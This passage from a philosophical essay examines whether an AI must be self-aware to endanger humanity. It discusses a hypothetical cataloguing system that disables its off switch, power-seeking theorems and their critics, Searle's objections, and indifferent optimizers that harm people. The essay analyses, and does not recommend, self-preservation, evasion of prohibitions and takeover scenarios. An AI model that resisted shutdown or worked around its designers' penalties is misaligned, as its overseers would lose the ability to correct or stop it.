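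The calculation contains a score for the finished catalogue and some probabilities, but no term for fear, experience or the value of existing. Valuing its own existence would add a term to the system's calculation, but in the first version the system disables the switch without that term.

However, the system must represent being on as a cause of success. If its model of the library left out the switch, it would estimate its chance of success from carrying on as usual at 1.0, when the true figure is 0.5, and it would leave the switch alone. So the motive requires a self-model, even if that model contains only the information that the catalogue won't get finished unless a particular machine keeps running.

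The outcome also depends on the system having a bad goal. Suppose the designers subtract 0.5 from the score of any outcome in which the system has disabled its switch. The penalty is larger than the 0.4 the system would gain by disabling the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. This is what Omohundro means by counteracting a drive explicitly. He doubts that such prohibitions are reliable, because a capable system would look for ways around them. For instance, a system given a revulsion to changing its own code might build another agent to do the forbidden work.

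*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raises another objection to Omohundro's chess robot. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers gave it. This is true of ordinary chess programs. They choose only among legal moves, so no amount of skill at chess would lead one to guard its power supply. But Omohundro's robot can also act in the world, buy books and break into computers, and it chooses among those actions by their effect on its chess. Skill alone therefore doesn't make a system dangerous. Its options must include dangerous actions, and its model of the world must connect those actions to its goal.

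### A theorem about keeping options open

One calculation about one library doesn't show that the motive is widespread. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something more general in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power, while others dismissed the idea as anthropomorphism, and the team wanted to find out what follows from the mathematics alone.

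They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent's world has four end states. Shutting down leads permanently to one of them, while staying on lets the agent reach any of the other three and remain there. Suppose also that only the end state matters, because the agent will spend nearly all its time in it. We don't know the agent's rewards, so we draw one at random for each end state, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so in 3 cases out of 4 the agent has to stay on to reach the best one.

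The three-in-four figure assumes that rewards are drawn independently at random, but the general theorem doesn't. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements, and the 10 falls on shutdown in 6 and on one of the other end states in 18. The researchers prove that, for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour ending in another state as favour shutdown. This is what they mean when they write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

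The imbalance grows with the number of alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions would favour staying alive, including the great majority that look nothing like the game's usual score. If one shutdown state and 999 alternatives were each given an independent random reward, staying on would lead to the best outcome in 99.9% of cases.

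"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average if its rewards were random. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state expects a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two states expects 2/3, because it can pick the better one. Having more options gives an agent more power in this sense, even before anyone knows its goal.

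The proof uses only one fact about shutdown, which is that an agent can't leave that state. Turner and colleagues point out that the result also implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever in any one particular spot in a room, so it isn't specifically about death. Shutdown is special because the robot can't come back from it, whereas it can walk away from a spot.

The theorem assumes even less self-awareness than the library example. The library system chooses by planning, so it needs to represent the switch. The theorem is about which choice is best, regardless of how a system arrives at it, so an optimal policy could be a table that lists an action for each state and contains no model of the agent.

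Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result is narrow. They prove it for optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas real systems learn policies that are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They write that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", but they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

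### Trained goals are not random draws

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to how the theorems count possible goals, because people don't choose an AI's goal at random. They choose what to reward, and they try to choose well. A theorem that ignores this shows "at most that some judgment should be applied" in designing AI, not what designers are likely to produce.

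He illustrates the problem with someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of these acts' true moral values would rank another act above helping her. (If the four values differ, helping ranks first in only 6 of the 24 arrangements, as shutdown does.) But nobody concludes that a moderately decent person will probably attack her. Having many bad options doesn't make a bad choice likely if something other than chance has shaped the person's motives.

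Thorstad also uses the counting argument to challenge its own conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 end states and the agent can reach only three others by staying on, then with independent random rewards the best end state lies in Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100. The same style of argument used to predict resistance to shutdown can therefore be used to predict that most agents would enter a harmless trap.

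He sees two possible answers. One is to accept that the agents would go into Dreamland, but then there is an easy way to make them safe. The other is that a sophisticated agent would recognize that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. That is surely right, but it means the values are no longer drawn independently, because they depend on what the agent cares about. We then can't infer much from the number of end states behind shutdown.

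The second answer suits the optimizer account better, and it weakens the account less than Thorstad's dilemma suggests. The library calculation starts from one definite goal that somebody chose for a good reason, rather than counting states or drawing goals at random, and the system still has a motive to disable the switch. It would have no reason to count sheep, because 97 ways of not finishing the catalogue are worth no more than one.

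Goals may be unsafe even when designers choose them deliberately. People want AI systems to finish long and difficult jobs, which are the ones a shutdown is most likely to interrupt. Deliberate choice could therefore produce more systems with a motive to stay on than picking goals at random would. It could also produce systems with strong protections for people. Which effect is larger depends on how well designers can control what a system learns, which the theorem doesn't cover.

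Turner has tried to extend the mathematics to trained systems. In a 2022 paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings would still produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes well beyond the proofs and needs its own argument. He is right, and even if the conjecture were true, "most settings" would again mean most possible settings rather than most of those developers would actually use.

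So the theorem is only weak evidence about the AI systems people will build, but it shows that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't have to come from anything like a human instinct.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and he still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He asks which choices those desires would make rational. If Sia has *n* options and a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing a certain kind, he counts that as a bias towards it.

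He finds that Sia will tend to be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her present desires and choices that give her more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's fear of existential catastrophe "at best weakly".

Gallow argues, in part, that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

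The milk errand is like the short job in the library, where disabling the switch only gets in the way. The longer job gives defenders of the optimizer account a reply. Disabling the switch there lowers the chance of success from 1.0 to 0.9, but that is still better than the 0.5 the system would get by leaving the switch alone. If disabling it lowered the chance to 0.4, the system would leave it alone. Gallow argues that nobody can assume favourable numbers in advance, which is a fair criticism of Bostrom's inference. But it doesn't show that the numbers will usually be unfavourable for the powerful systems and long tasks that worry people.

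Gallow's results are also limited because he draws desires at random from the space of all possible desires. Such a desire might assign a separate value to every detail of the universe, or might be a desire to die as soon as possible. Few people would train a system to have desires like these. Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but he sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. His results and the theorem of Turner and colleagues therefore have the same weakness when applied to real machines, even though people cite them on opposite sides.

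Both papers find a bias towards keeping options open. Turner and colleagues call this power, while Gallow denies that it amounts to power in any ordinary sense. An agent that can choose among a hundred dances tomorrow has more options than one that can't, but it is no more dangerous.

Other philosophers have challenged parts of instrumental convergence without using random goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support dangerous convergence. This is a problem for general statements such as "resources promote almost any goal", which leave open what the resources are being compared with. It is less of a problem for the off-switch case, where the system compares two specific actions and picks the one with the higher expected score.

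Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Omohundro expects the chess robot to refuse an offer to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Southan, Ward and Semler object that an agent can fail to take the means to a goal only while it has that goal, so abandoning the goal is not in itself such a failure.

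If that is correct, an agent can change its goals without being irrational. But the optimizer account depends on a prediction about behaviour, and a system that scores every action by its expected effect on chess will give a low score to accepting the new goal. Gallow's finding of a bias towards desire preservation also supports this prediction. Even a system that had no tendency to preserve its goals could have a motive to disable its switch while it had them.

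### How much power a system would seek

Even a system that seeks some power might not seek enough to endanger everyone. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help with many different goals.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

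The fear of extinction is justified only if something at least as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true. Thorstad wants money because it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Almost nobody seeks total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

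Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

These examples all involve agents who care about something besides their main aim, so they count against the bad-goal premise more than against instrumental convergence. A system that gave no weight to people would lack the restraint that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. But his examples show how heavily the argument depends on that premise. If even modest concern for people would prevent disaster, defenders of the optimizer account must explain why designers would fail to instil that much.

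Bostrom argues that giving an AI a modest goal isn't enough to keep it from seeking power. Suppose a system only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the previous one, but the system continues as long as nothing else has a higher expected score. It could therefore pursue unlimited resources.

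The argument works only if taking resources doesn't lower the system's own score. Suppose another round of checks would raise its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. If its score fell by just 0.001 whenever it took something people needed, the loss would outweigh the gain, so in this case a very slight concern for people is enough to stop it.

Thorstad examines a 2015 formal model in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. Suppose *c* is the most that events in one region could matter to the agent. The agent will still strip that region of its resources if using them elsewhere gains it more than *c*. If humans live there, their safety depends on how *c* compares with what the agent could gain from their resources. That gain is tiny for the paperclip-checker but has no obvious limit for a system that wants as many decimals of pi as possible.

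Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a high weight, so that the agent would tend to move resources *towards* people. He also suggests capping the total value that an agent can get from its goal, or telling it to ignore any act that humans would probably judge a moral catastrophe. The model gives no reason to think these remedies would fail, so he is right that it doesn't demonstrate a lasting threat. But neither he nor the model shows that engineers can carry them out in a trained system, where nobody sets the weight directly as they would in a formula.

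### Language models and the classical picture

In Omohundro and Bostrom's classical picture, which predates the rise of language models, a goal-directed system keeps one stable final goal. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are built around language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to give responses that people approve of or that solve problems. Nobody writes a final goal into these systems. Critics argue that the classical picture therefore describes a machine that people aren't building.

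A language model may help write a poem in one conversation and look for bugs in a program in the next. Its apparent aims change with its instructions, and it may have no single outcome that it pursues across conversations. Without a lasting goal, the model would have no obvious reason to protect itself, because ending the poetry conversation wouldn't interrupt any larger project.

These models don't necessarily have a goal just because training rewards them for something. Thorstad distinguishes external optimization, which is what training rewards, from internal optimization, which is what the system learns to aim at. Training might reward a model for humanlike text without producing a model that wants there to be as much humanlike text as possible. He adds that not everyone expects AI systems to learn to optimize anything internally. Gallow similarly asks why a system couldn't play chess,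 manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of those things, or wanting anything else.

Omohundro had a reply to this objection long before it was raised. He defines an intelligent system by what it does, and says in his talk that he doesn't care whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He expects all such systems to become more like the classical picture as they grow more powerful. His reason comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, spending money and never getting anywhere better. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would find such inconsistencies in itself and remove them, until it behaved as though it were maximizing a single score.

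Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt that an agent would remove all its inconsistencies. If it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them, it loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. So a powerful language model could remain inconsistent for as long as nobody took advantage of it.

A more modest reply doesn't require a language model to become a perfect maximizer. Developers increasingly use these models as agents, which carry out long tasks by choosing one action after another. During the task, such an agent may select actions by their expected effect on the result. The library calculation requires only that, even if the goal disappears when the task is finished. The reply also doesn't depend on the much stronger claim, which Cappelen and colleagues attribute to Cappelen and Dever, that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions.

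But a temporary goal may produce only a temporary motive, and disabling one switch is a much smaller act than destroying humanity. A model trained on human writing may also absorb some human scruples. Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments, though he grants that understanding what is wrong differs from being motivated to avoid it. The classical picture may describe a language-model agent during a task but not the model as a whole. Experiments in which models face a shutdown, discussed later, are one way to test how closely it fits.

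### Whether self-awareness would close the gaps

The optimizer account has serious gaps. Its supporters haven't shown that trained goals will leave out human survival, that systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale, or that language models will come to resemble the classical picture. Someone sympathetic to Zhao might take these gaps as evidence for the necessity claim, arguing that self-awareness is what the account lacks.

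But the argument has the same gaps when applied to a self-aware system. If the library system had experiences, its designers might still have included a strong concern for people, or forgotten to. A language model might have a different aim in each conversation whether or not it had experiences. And a self-aware system could be content with a little power, as most self-aware people are. Reflective self-consciousness might make more of a difference, since a system with that ability could revise a bad goal or a good one, but the objections don't imply that it would choose the dangerous direction.

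None of the gaps requires self-awareness to fill it. Training could give a system a lasting goal that puts no weight on human survival, whether or not the system feels anything or ever examines that goal. Thorstad and Gallow give good reasons to think that a dangerous system is less likely than Bostrom's argument suggests. But those reasons apply whether or not a machine is self-aware, so they don't support the claim that only a self-aware machine could pose the danger. To use them to support it, a defender of that claim would have to show that a system can't have goals without being conscious.

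## Whether goals and hostility require consciousness

Many people think it obvious that a machine without feelings can't want anything, and therefore can't be hostile to anyone. If they are right, the optimizer account fails, because all of it depends on the machine having a goal. "Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, since on this view wanting something is partly a matter of feeling.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

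In May 1960 *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, which people took to mean that its makers would always control it.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and changed the weight of each factor to fit the games that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer.

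Wiener also worries that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He compares them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. A working off switch doesn't help an owner who learns too late that he needs it. A bottle factory set to maximize production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. If people can't interrupt a machine in time, Wiener writes, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

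Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

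But Wiener's warning requires only subsidiary intentions. The factory owner intends to make bottles, and making bottles that nobody will buy follows from that intention as he stated it. Samuel is right that the machine's purpose comes from people, but that purpose can still have consequences that nobody wanted.

Wiener didn't think machines had a will. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, quotes him as saying that the dangers of machines are "not those of an independent will" but of human stupidity in material form. Samuel agreed with this remark but complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". That is a reasonable complaint about blame, but Wiener's warning was about what machines would do. His 1960 article does compare intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master, and a slave has purposes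 of his own, but the bottle factory example doesn't depend on that comparison.

Something like the bottle factory has since happened. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, according to *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Samuel could have called this a malfunction, which he had allowed for. The case still shows that software can do great damage before people stop it, without wanting anything.

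### Searle's review of Bostrom

The American philosopher John Searle made a more careful case in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in an essay called "What Your Computer Can't Know". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Running a program doesn't make a machine conscious.
2. Without consciousness, no belief, desire or motive is real.
3. A superintelligent computer would set out to destroy humanity only if it had a real motive to do so.
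4. Therefore superintelligent computers won't rise up and kill us by themselves.

Searle had defended the first premise since 1980 with his Chinese room argument, which New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) summarizes. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge set of English instructions for answering Chinese messages. People outside think they are having a conversation in Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle holds that a computer is in the same position, because it also handles symbols by rules without understanding what they mean.

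The 2014 review adds that computation depends on an observer. A person who adds two and two really is adding, whereas a pocket calculator goes through electrical states that count as addition only because conscious people can interpret them that way. In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle applied the same distinction to information, which he said exists in books, computers and temperature gauges only in a form derived from conscious minds.

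Searle allowed that an artificial brain made of some other material might be conscious if it duplicated what real brains do, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without being made of muscle. A conscious artificial brain could then have a real motive to harm us. This makes Searle's position a version of the necessity claim, but one that requires phenomenal consciousness, whereas Zhao's requires reflective self-consciousness. Zhao considers an unconscious machine safe because humans can be expected to control it, while Searle thinks it has no motives that would make it rebel.

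Arguments similar to the self-consciousness account also appear outside China. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI also discusses, argued in 2014 that AI would be a tool and not a threat, because nobody was close to building a "sentient volitional intelligence" that could mean people harm. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI Can't be Conscious" among thirteen technical objections that sceptics raise against worrying about AI.

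### What Searle concedes

The necessity claim can fail even if its first two premises, which philosophers have debated for decades, are both true. The third premise is weak, for reasons that follow from Searle's own concessions.

Searle grants that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognized. An unconscious machine could therefore kill everyone, but Searle denies that it could set out to do so on its own. This leaves out the case Wiener described, in which people give a machine some other goal and the killing follows from it. Nobody has programmed that machine to kill, and it has no motive in Searle's sense.

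Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarizes Searle as holding that computers endanger us only if people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Those comparisons count against Searle's view, because a campfire can accidentally burn down a forest even though nobody misused it and the fire had no will.

Searle's point about observers doesn't support the premise. Even if a temperature gauge holds information only because people can read it, a boiler wired to the gauge still comes on when the house gets cold and nobody is home. The electrical states have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them. His comparison with the heart supports the same conclusion. A simulated heart is useless to a patient because it moves no blood, but a program connected to machinery does move things.

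Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed in the same essay, shared Searle's low opinion of machine minds but not his confidence. In his letter to the same magazine, Floridi agreed that digital systems can't think and called them no cleverer than a toaster. He thought the pressing problem was what people's surroundings increasingly enable such systems to do.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström uses another of Searle's concessions, that a program might in principle duplicate the whole outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström calls the states that produce this behaviour z-beliefs and z-desires, with "z" for zombie, the philosophers' word for a being that acts like a person but feels nothing. A human can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate can form the corresponding z-desire and will act on it in the same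 way.

He also gives a less exotic example. A chess program plays many fast games against itself and adjusts the values it gives to positions. It may come to give a high value to having both its rooks on the c-file (the third column from the left) when the pawns stand in a certain way, though no programmer told it to. The program then moves its rooks there, and its opponent has to deal with them whether the program desired this or only z-desired it.

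The chess example shows that a program can acquire a subsidiary goal without feeling anything, but a chess program can choose only among legal moves. A program that formed a subsidiary goal of removing people would threaten them only if it also had dangerous options and the ability to carry them out. Searle's argument gives no reason to think that unconscious machines will lack either.

Searle anticipated the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. He granted that it is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess, but argued that if people are worried about a *malicious* superintelligence, the malice has to be real. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that many of the dangers don't involve malice. For example, a machine that people train by approving of its actions might modify the people because that is the easiest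 way to get more approval.

MIRI notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* assumes nothing about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning motives or other mental states that are really about something. Bostrom thinks Searle is wrong to deny that machines could have it, but says the question seems irrelevant to the book.

### Predicting a machine without knowing what it feels

People predict each other by asking what someone wants, what they believe, and what would be sensible given both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and one of his main examples was a chess computer. Anyone who plays chess can treat a strong program as if it wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. Nobody can predict its next move by following the currents in its circuits, and even its programmers can rarely do so by reading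 the code.

Dennett went further and held that there is nothing more to having a belief or desire than being predictable in this way. Searle rejected that, but the reply to him needs only the more modest claim that the predictions work. Searle writes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing. MIRI answers by imagining someone trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush him. He would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and knowing whether it met Searle's definition of a chess player wouldn't help him.

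David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, proposes measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that systems that were superintelligent in this sense would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". A commenter quotes the passage in Forumite's discussion thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022).

Russell's argument about the program that will destroy the human race goes a step further, since it starts from complete knowledge of what the program will do. Write H for "it causes the harm", B for a full description of its behaviour and E for "it has experiences". Then Russell's claim is that

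P(H | B, E) = P(H | B).

Once we know everything the program will do, learning that it has experiences can't change our prediction. The equation is hard to dispute, but it doesn't mean that P(H | E) equals P(H). Nobody can predict everything a large neural network will do, so in practice consciousness might be a useful clue to its behavior.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of conscious AIs would care about people, compared with 20% of those that aren't conscious. Suppose also that an AI that cares never causes a catastrophe, while one that doesn't has a 25% chance of causing one.

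- Conscious: 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10
- Not conscious: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

With these numbers, a conscious AI is half as risky as one that isn't conscious. Consciousness matters here only as evidence about whether the machine cares, so anyone who already knew that would learn nothing more about the risk from knowing whether it was conscious. If conscious machines were more often cruel, a conscious AI would be the riskier one. The strong necessity claim requires a much more extreme assumption than either of these, that no machine without experiences could cause the catastrophe.

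Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, expresses a similar view in a passage that VanRullen quotes. Bengio says that consciousness may not be necessary for superintelligence and won't necessarily matter to the risk, and that "the capabilities and intentions" of such systems will matter most. Searle would object to the word "intentions", since he thinks nothing has intentions without consciousness. Bengio therefore answers Searle only if he means "intentions" in the thin sense in which Häggström's chess program intends to double its rooks.

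### Two separate dimensions

VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions. He argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence but does not change with consciousness. He thinks people confuse the two because more intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives, so they expect AI to become more conscious at the same rate as it becomes more capable.

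VanRullen's example of a conscious AI with the intelligence of a mouse can't show that a machine could be extremely intelligent and feel nothing. The claim that AI must be conscious to threaten human survival depends on whether such a machine is possible.

VanRullen acknowledges that the points on his graph are illustrations rather than measurements, and that the dangerous corner would be empty if conscious supremacy is true. The graph therefore shows his view that the dimensions are independent but does not prove it. Chess programs support his view in one narrow field, since they play far better than people and few would say that they feel anything.

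### Whether real agency requires consciousness

Some philosophers still defend Searle's second premise. Those who believe in "phenomenal intentionality" hold that thoughts are about things ultimately because of what it is like to have them. VanRullen reports that, according to some current theories of consciousness, including integrated information theory and the neuroscientist Anil Seth's biological naturalism, conventional silicon hardware could not have experiences. Anyone who accepted both views would conclude that no ordinary computer really intends anything.

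People who disagree about whether a machine really wants anything can still agree about what it will do. If a follower of Searle and a follower of Dennett both know chess, they will bet on the same next move by a chess program, and afterwards they will still disagree about whether the program *wanted* the queen. The same should be true of an AI that runs a power station. Their disagreement may affect who is to blame for an accident and whether switching the AI off would wrong it, but it gives neither of them a reason to expect fewer accidents.

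The claim that agency requires consciousness could also mean, more strongly, that nothing can plan flexibly across many fields and over long periods unless it has experiences. Someone who believed this would instead predict that an unconscious AI would fail at long and unfamiliar tasks, and experiments could show whether it did. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to say what problem it evolved to solve. But Searle can't easily make this claim about what unconscious machines can do, because he has allowed that a program might duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly.

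VanRullen thinks that current language models lack grounding, the links between words and what a system perceives and does. A person connects "chocolate" with its taste and smell, while a language model learns the word mainly from its place among other words. VanRullen uses this only to argue that these models lack experience, and he explicitly leaves open whether thought or intelligence requires grounding. His argument therefore doesn't show that a model can't have goals about the world outside the text. Once someone connects a model to tools, it can also affect that world without grounding, for example by writing a command that opens a valve.

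### Hostility and indifference

Searle asks about malice, and Zhao traces hostility to human desires and values. On the optimizer account, a machine needs neither malice nor human desires and values to harm people. It can do so by giving them no weight. In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, Russell says his concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He explains that a system optimizing a function of many variables will often push some of them to extreme values if its objective doesn't depend on them. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible for them.

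Suppose that Wiener's bottle factory draws on a river that supplies 100 units of water a day, that each unit makes one bottle, and that a town downstream needs 40 units. If an AI runs the factory and its score is the number of bottles, the best plan is to use all 100 units. The town gets no water, even though the AI is not hostile to it. Now suppose that the designers subtract 2 points for every unit the town is short. Using 60 units still scores 60, but using 61 scores 61 − 2 = 59, and using all 100 scores 100 − 80 = 20. The AI therefore uses 60 units, and the town gets the 40 it needs.

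More generally, suppose a system's score is *G* + *wH*, where *G* is how well it achieves its goal, *H* is how well people fare, and *w* is the weight it gives *H*. This weight is negative for a hostile system, zero for an indifferent one, and positive for a caring one. The table compares what the three systems do when they could harm people.

| | Harm helps its goal | Harm makes no difference to its goal | Harm sets its goal back |
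| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | harms them | harms them | harms them if the cost is small enough |
| Indifferent | harms them | has no reason either way | leaves them alone |
| Caring | harms them only if the gain is large enough | leaves them alone | leaves them alone |

Hostility makes a machine dangerous in more situations, so Zhao is right to fear it. A hostile machine would seek people out, whereas the indifferent factory would leave the town its water if another source were cheaper. But in the first column, where people have something the machine can use, the indifferent machine does the same as the hostile one. Even hostility in this sense doesn't require consciousness, since a programmer can give human welfare a negative weight as easily as a positive one.

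Zhao wants to keep human desires and values out of AI because he sees them as the source of cruelty. But in an AI that still has a task to carry out, removing every human value removes concern for people along with malice, which leaves *w* at zero. His advice would therefore protect people from a cruel machine but not from the bottle factory.

MIRI compares a powerful AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them because it is better at getting limited resources. The comparison shows that hatred is unnecessary, which is all the reply to Searle requires. It is harder to say how often indifference would lead to disaster. MIRI suggests asking how often non-domesticated species treat humans as friends, rather than as obstacles or food. But developers train AI systems partly to be helpful and harmless, which is more like domestication, so the comparison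 with wild species assumes that this training will fail.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, objects that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a good objection to stories about proud or resentful machines, but it doesn't apply to the factory example, which involves no wish to dominate the town. MIRI replies with the argument from instrumental convergence, which depends on assumptions about capability and opportunity.

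### A few purposeful acts

Searle mistakenly infers from a machine's lack of feelings that it will have no effect. People on the other side often see a machine do something that looks purposeful a few times and mistakenly infer that it has a stable goal it will pursue everywhere.

In a famous example, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp bring a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leave it at the entrance, go in to inspect the burrow, and come out to drag the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a little way off during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He did this about forty times, and the wasp did the same each time, although he also found other wasps that caught on after a few tries. The explanation that the wasp wants to check that the nest is safe fits the first inspection well but predicts the later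 ones badly.

Suppose an AI copies its own files to another computer before each of three upgrades. It may have a goal of surviving, or it may have learned from its training data that careful engineers make backups before an upgrade. Both explanations predict all three copies, so the copies are no evidence for one over the other. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a case where they predict different things, such as an upgrade to some other program, which would lead to a backup only if the AI had learned the engineers' habit, or an announcement that the AI will be deleted with no upgrade.

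This mistake is easy to make because adopting the intentional stance takes so little. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm predicts no more than saying that it turns the heating on below 19 degrees. Describing a machine as having a goal becomes useful when it predicts behaviour that a simpler rule doesn't, especially when someone blocks the machine's usual route and it finds another. The optimizer account needs goals of that kind, since a machine that gave up or changed its aim at the first obstacle could hardly overcome human resistance.

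By that description, such a goal has to be stable and flexible, but it doesn't have to involve feeling. It doesn't have to involve reflection either, since the chess program acquired its preference for the c-file without considering whether winning was worthwhile. Zhao can accept all this because, unlike Searle, he doesn't need to deny that an unconscious machine has goals. He can say that it will pursue them only within the rules people gave it.

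## Whether a machine without self-awareness is confined to its given rules

Zhao believes that no algorithm, however powerful, can change the preset rules of the machine that runs it. If he is right, the necessity claim is stronger for two reasons. A machine that can't go beyond its rules should be easier to control. It might also never become dangerous, because getting past people who are trying to stop it would probably take methods that nobody had given it. Dangerous capability would then depend on self-awareness, which would be the best defense of the necessity claim.

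"Self-awareness" here means reflective self-consciousness, the sense that matters most to Zhao. The part on high intelligence, at the end, is about experience.

### The argument from Gödel

Zhao's support for this belief is an analogy with the incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, each of which consists of some axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Zhao's argument has five steps:

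1. A formal system can derive one theorem after another, but it doesn't by itself produce a statement about itself.
2. It took Gödel, working from outside, to make such a system refer to itself.
3. A Turing machine is in the same position as a formal system.
4. So a Turing machine can't reflect on its own rules unless someone gives it that ability.
5. Without reflection it can't revise its rules or invent new ones, so it computes but doesn't create.

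The third step is reasonable, because a Turing machine can carry out the derivations of any formal system. The trouble is in the first.

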